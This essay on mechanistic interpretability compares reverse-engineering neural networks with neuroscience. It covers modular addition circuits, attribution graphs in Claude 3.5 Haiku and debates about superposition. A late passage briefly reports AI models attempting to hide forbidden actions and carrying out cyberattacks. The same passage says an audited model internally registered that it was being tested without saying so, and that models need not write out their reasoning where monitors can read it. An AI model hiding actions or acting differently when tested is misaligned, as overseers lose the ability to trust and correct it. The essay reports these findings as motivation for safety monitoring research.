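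He and colleagues also explained which frequency each neuron ends up with. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and one that starts strong and well aligned outgrows the rest. Why training favours waves at all is less settled. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier studies had not fully answered this, and proposes an explanation based on the statistics of the training examples.

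### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks trained on the same task seemed to use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's algorithm the Clock. They then trained a transformer with its attention fixed to mix the two embeddings equally, and found that it used a procedure they called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies just below 12. The midpoint of 10 and 2 lies further down the same vertical line, and the midpoint of 8 and 4 lies further still, below the centre. All these pairs add up to 12. Pairs with a different sum modulo 12 have midpoints on a different line, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre,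 where all the lines cross.

The networks in this study added modulo 59, and the Pizza score for each frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The second factor is the Clock score. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 33% with one circle and recovered to 91% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Like Marr's decimal and binary calculators, the two algorithms give the same answers under ordinary conditions, but they can differ under harder ones, such as having only one circle to work with.

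Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later challenged this division in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc of midpoints in both. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found the Clock and Pizza designs almost indistinguishable in where their neurons were most active. They concluded that a true Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

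McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks share one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, each frequency in the networks favours a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. Frequency 14, for instance, favours 17 and its neighbours 9 and 25. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks follow this pattern.

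The evidence that the published Clock forms midpoints is strong because it comes from the disputed network itself. But the two published networks differed in how much their scores depended on a − b, so they may share a first step and differ later. The five frequencies and the final scoring formula are not in dispute. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures.

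### Many explanations for one network

Even at a fixed level of detail, several incompatible explanations can pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

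Researchers often start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when they remove everything else. In a network with nine neurons, including its inputs and output, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They also found an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit, each treating every neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

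Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for its steps inside the network. To test a match, they copy the activity of some neurons from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching their steps to parts of the network.

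As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Selecting for simplicity still did not leave a single interpretation.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. But the problem occurs in real models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different, interchangeable circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found alternative circuits, more often when the model was unsure of its answer.

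The tests become even weaker if researchers can choose any mathematical translation between a network's activity and an algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network. In experiments, even networks with random weights came close to a perfect match. Researchers therefore have to limit the translation, for instance to weighted sums, and justify that limit separately.

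This ambiguity differs from degeneracy in the crab's ganglion, where the underlying conductances can't be inferred from the rhythm. Here the researchers know every weight, and the weights determine what the network will do in any experiment, but not the best short description of how it does it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

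Nanda's explanation does well by that standard because the team showed that what it leaves out contributes nothing useful to the scores. It is therefore far more credible than any of the 45,543 explanations of XOR, though researchers later disagreed about the middle of the computation. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which proposed a rival explanation for networks trained on a related task, advises researchers to treat such mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly.

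### What made recovery possible

Nanda's team knew the network's exact weights and could run as many experiments as they liked, without noise or damage to the network. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the microprocessor and learned very little, so these were not enough on their own. Nanda's team also knew the network's only task, addition, because they had chosen it, and they could check all 12,769 possible inputs.

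The researchers also recognised the mathematics, because waves and trigonometric identities are familiar and a Fourier transform made the pattern obvious. As with the fly's compass, they could compare what they saw with a precise theory.

An earlier study found that networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) found the pattern by putting the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Counting from 0, 2 is in place 2 and 6 is in place 3. Adding these places gives 5, and the number in place 5 is 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7. Relabelling the numbers by their places turns multiplication into addition, and the network's weights then show the same kind of sparse waves as those of a network that adds. Without this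 relabelling, a researcher who had every weight could still have concluded that the network had no simple algorithm.

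## Large language models compared with brains

The addition network had 512 neurons and one task. A large language model has billions of weights and can translate, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. Its developers can still read every weight and record every neuron, but they don't know how the model does most of what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges this in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

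In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published two papers on recovering the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from October 2024. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. Like the addition network, it is a transformer, with attention heads that move information between tokens, but it has many layers.

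### Why one neuron can have several meanings

One neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many neurons in language models also respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Four neurons, for example, can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair. Neurons 1 and 2 could represent boats, 3 and 4 taxes, 1 and 3 music, and 2 and 4 snow, with two pairs left over. Neuron 1 would then fire for both boats and music, so its activity alone wouldn't show which one the text is about. The active pair identifies the concept unless two concepts occur together. A text about taxes on boats would activate all four neurons, and so would a text about music in the snow.

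Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once, as in most text, where a passage mentions only a tiny fraction of the things it could. The gain in capacity can be large because a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and real networks can also use larger groups and different levels of activity.

### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to find the combinations of neurons that each represent a single concept. They do this by training a second network, a sparse dictionary, to describe the first network's activity using a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. In the four-neuron example, an ideal dictionary would have six features, one for each pair.

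Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a version whose features take their input from one layer and predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will output. Simplified, its training minimises

cost = (error in the predicted outputs)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. If λ is zero, any number of features can be active, and the dictionary may be no easier to interpret than the neurons. If λ is very large, few features are active but they predict the outputs badly. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers labelled features by reading passages of text that activated them.

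Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model", which the researchers can study instead of the original. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features affected one another and the answer. Each arrow has a strength:

effect of A on B = activity of A × weight from A to B

If unit A has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 onto unit B, it contributes 1 to B's input. If unit C has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2 onto B, it contributes −0.6, so B's total input is 0.4. A connectome shows every route a signal could take, whereas an attribution graph shows the routes that mattered on one occasion.

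Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

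The method can also reveal steps that aren't visible in the output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it started the line that ended with that word. The researchers inserted features for a chosen rhyme word at that point in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, which run in parallel:

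| Path | What its features respond to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels in the first row are approximate, so they don't quite add up. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough path can be off by as much as 4 without changing the result.

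To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because the pairs that add up to about 92 lie along a diagonal. A feature for last digits of 6 and 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots.

Children usually learn to add the last digits, write down the 5 from 15 and carry the 1. The model has also memorised the sums of single digits, but it doesn't need to carry anything because the rough path already accounts for the size of the answer. Yet when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. They drew the graph for that conversation too and found the same two paths.

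The model's account was therefore wrong. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Asking a trained network how it works may therefore not save the work of studying it directly.

The model also uses the same features in tasks that don't look like arithmetic. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the model completed a citation to that volume, the feature for last digits of 6 and 9 was active, apparently because 36 added to 1959 gives the year. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They couldn't explain what leads the model to use addition when completing a citation.

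Lindsey and colleagues cite two other studies that describe addition in language models differently. One found a collection of separate rules of thumb, and the other found the Clock algorithm, with numbers arranged along a helix. Different models may add differently, and each research method may also reveal only part of what a model does.

### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement model only approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest dictionary for a small 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's for 50% of them. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting an earlier kind of dictionary at a single layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the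 computing power.

To study a particular prompt, Anthropic's researchers add the difference between the two models back in at each layer. This makes the outputs match exactly, but the added terms are unexplained. The match also doesn't guarantee that the two models work the same way, so they could respond differently to a perturbation.

The graphs leave out much of what attention does. They show which information moved from one token to another, but not why. When the model gave the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, so the graph did not include it.

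A full graph can have millions of arrows. Removing about nine-tenths of the features typically reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only 20%, but the remaining graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then group similar features by hand to make a diagram people can follow.

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The perturbations are good evidence that the described mechanisms are real, but they don't show that the method would work on most of what the model does, or that the other three-quarters of prompts involve equally simple steps.

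The features can also be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that different teams' maps of the same model did not match, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such problems to a brain imaging experiment. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance, so some brain regions seemed to respond. Meloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods, including sparse dictionaries, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Because these networks have learned nothing, they are useful controls,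 much like a shuffled connectome.

### A dispute about superposition

In 2026 several researchers argued that much of this untangling was unnecessary. One of them, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he now thinks he misread the circuit, because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons to recover the car feature.

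He also retrained the same kind of image network with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense to him in the original network, but 99% to 100% did in the improved one, which had the same size and training data.

He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using cruder tools on an older model. He thinks many neurons seem to have unrelated jobs because they develop in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

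Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model makes the model more likely to write "John". It activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, which otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

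In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict when those neurons fire. They also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%, according to the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). The post adds that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether the methods apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

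If these results hold up, researchers can study the original network directly and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces. But the evidence is new, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis whose percentages depend on what counts as one job. A description of every neuron would also only list the network's parts, while an algorithm-level account would have to explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer, as the formula did for the addition network.

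### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to train networks so that their mechanisms are easier to find. OpenAI researchers did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron could connect to only a few others.

For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead disabled only the small circuit for a task, performance on that task fell sharply. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

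*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary networks.

The result resembles the simulations in which penalizing wiring produced modules, except that OpenAI's researchers limited connections to make the network readable. Researchers can't learn much from either result about how to read an existing network that learned without such a limit. OpenAI's researchers have tried to address this with "bridges", which translate between the activity of an ordinary network and that of a sparse one trained alongside it. The sparse network might still use a different mechanism, so researchers would have to test any explanation on the ordinary network.

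### The retreat from complete explanation

Two leading interpretability teams no longer have explaining models completely as their main goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network, announced that his team at Google DeepMind was changing direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the change as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them.

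Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could make AI safer immediately or within about 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

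One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made faster progress. The other reasons are more urgent. AI models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internal activity.

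*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method to find cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so.

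Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even a true description would cover only what information is present at one moment, not the steps that produced it. This is closer to decoding a mouse's position from its neurons than to explaining how the mouse finds its way. Such descriptions may be enough to catch a dangerous model. Neither team's decision shows that full explanation is impossible. Goodfire's researchers still pursue it, and Cammarata expects AI agents to speed up the work by running many experiments on neurons and circuits.

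### Access to brains and to trained networks

Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. The table extends his comparison.

| | Brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parameters | Maps show synapses but few of the numbers that govern them | Developers can read every weight exactly |
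| Recording every unit | Not yet possible with every spike resolved | Possible for any number of inputs, without noise |
| Repeatable perturbation | Responses vary between trials, and the tissue can suffer damage | Researchers can change any unit or weight and then restore it |
| Identical copies | Every animal is different | Researchers anywhere can study exact copies |
| Uniform parts | Many cell types with different channels | A few kinds of unit, with known equations |
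| Hidden chemical signals | Neuromodulators and peptides act outside synapses | None |
| Objective and history | Researchers have to infer both | Developers choose the objective and can save every stage of training |
| Change during use | Synapses and responses keep changing | Weights usually stay fixed |

Copying a network is trivial, for the reasons given in the rows on parameters, uniform parts and chemical signals. The weights and a few equations are enough to emulate it perfectly. These advantages help less with understanding the network. Olah thought people could read algorithms directly off a network's weights, though he admitted it was tricky. Researchers have done this for the addition network, but for only small parts of large models.

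Artificial neural networks are easy to alter, so researchers can test an explanation of one by building what it describes. Olah mentions a project in which Cammarata and others rewrote a large part of an image network from scratch and put their version into the original. Neuroscientists can't run this test on a brain, because nobody can replace a piece of cortex with a circuit built from a theory of how it works.

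Olah also valued a technique that starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly alters it to make a chosen neuron fire more. Whatever appears in the final image helped to activate the neuron, so the technique can distinguish, for example, a neuron that detects whole dogs' heads from one that detects ears. Neuroscientists can do this with an artificial network that imitates an animal's neurons, but Olah points out that the image may then contain details that activate the artificial network and not the real neurons.

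Exact copies of a network let researchers build on each other's work. Olah and his colleagues all knew a particular neuron in a standard image network as a car detector, and anyone could examine it again. Researchers who study mouse cortex eventually lose access to each neuron they record, and another mouse has no exact counterpart. Worm researchers come closest to Olah's situation because the worm's neurons are named.

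Repetition can also make a network easier to reverse engineer. In image networks, many neurons are copies of one detector applied to different parts of the picture. Olah counted only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early stages of one network, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Language models also apply the same weights to every token, but they still contain far more distinct parts. No one could study a dictionary of 30 million features one entry at a time.

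Part of a language model can have different effects in different contexts, even though the model's weights are fixed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that add 4 and 5 normally push the model towards answering 9. When the prompt was (4 + 5) × 3, the model also used the 9 as an intermediate step and answered 27. Neuromodulators similarly let one crab circuit produce several rhythms, but in a language model every influence passes through weights that researchers can inspect.

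Knowing the training objective is less useful than the table suggests. It helped with the addition network, which performed only one task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which draws on grammar, arithmetic, geography and much else. Knowing that objective doesn't explain what a particular neuron does, just as knowing that animals need to survive and reproduce doesn't explain what a particular brain cell does. Researchers still have to find the smaller tasks that the model or brain performs to meet those broad goals.

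Access to a model's training history is a greater advantage. Cammarata could watch the "do it yourself" neuron develop, as Nanda's team had watched the adding algorithm develop. Biologists can study young animals, but they can't replay an animal's development or its evolution. But researchers outside the AI companies often lack the most capable models' training data and the versions saved during training.

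### What brains and networks have in common, and where brains are easier

Nobody designed language models or brains part by part. Lindsey and colleagues compare training with evolution, since both follow simple principles and produce intricate mechanisms. Neither process normally favours mechanisms that people can understand. Lillicrap and Kording's argument that the recipe for learning is much simpler than its product applies to both language models and brains. Researchers can have complete data and still not know which patterns matter, as the microprocessor study also found.

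Brains are in some ways easier to reverse engineer than trained networks. Their neurons come in types that differ in shape, chemistry and the genes they use, and cells of one type often do related jobs. Researchers can use genetic tools to target one type at a time, as they did with the fly's compass neurons. Nearly all the neurons in one layer of a transformer follow the same equation, so researchers can distinguish them only by their weights and activity.

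Biologists also get clues from anatomy, such as the ring layout of the fly's compass, but a neuron's position within a transformer layer means nothing. Shuffling a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would not change the network's outputs. Biologists can also see where many signals enter and leave the brain by following the nerves from the eyes and to the muscles, whereas a language model's output is all text.

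Neuroscientists can also compare related species. A circuit that many species share, such as the insect compass, probably does something important, and a simpler animal may have a version that is easier to study. Interpretability researchers can train similar networks to compare. Cammarata trained versions of his image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that a small version had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.
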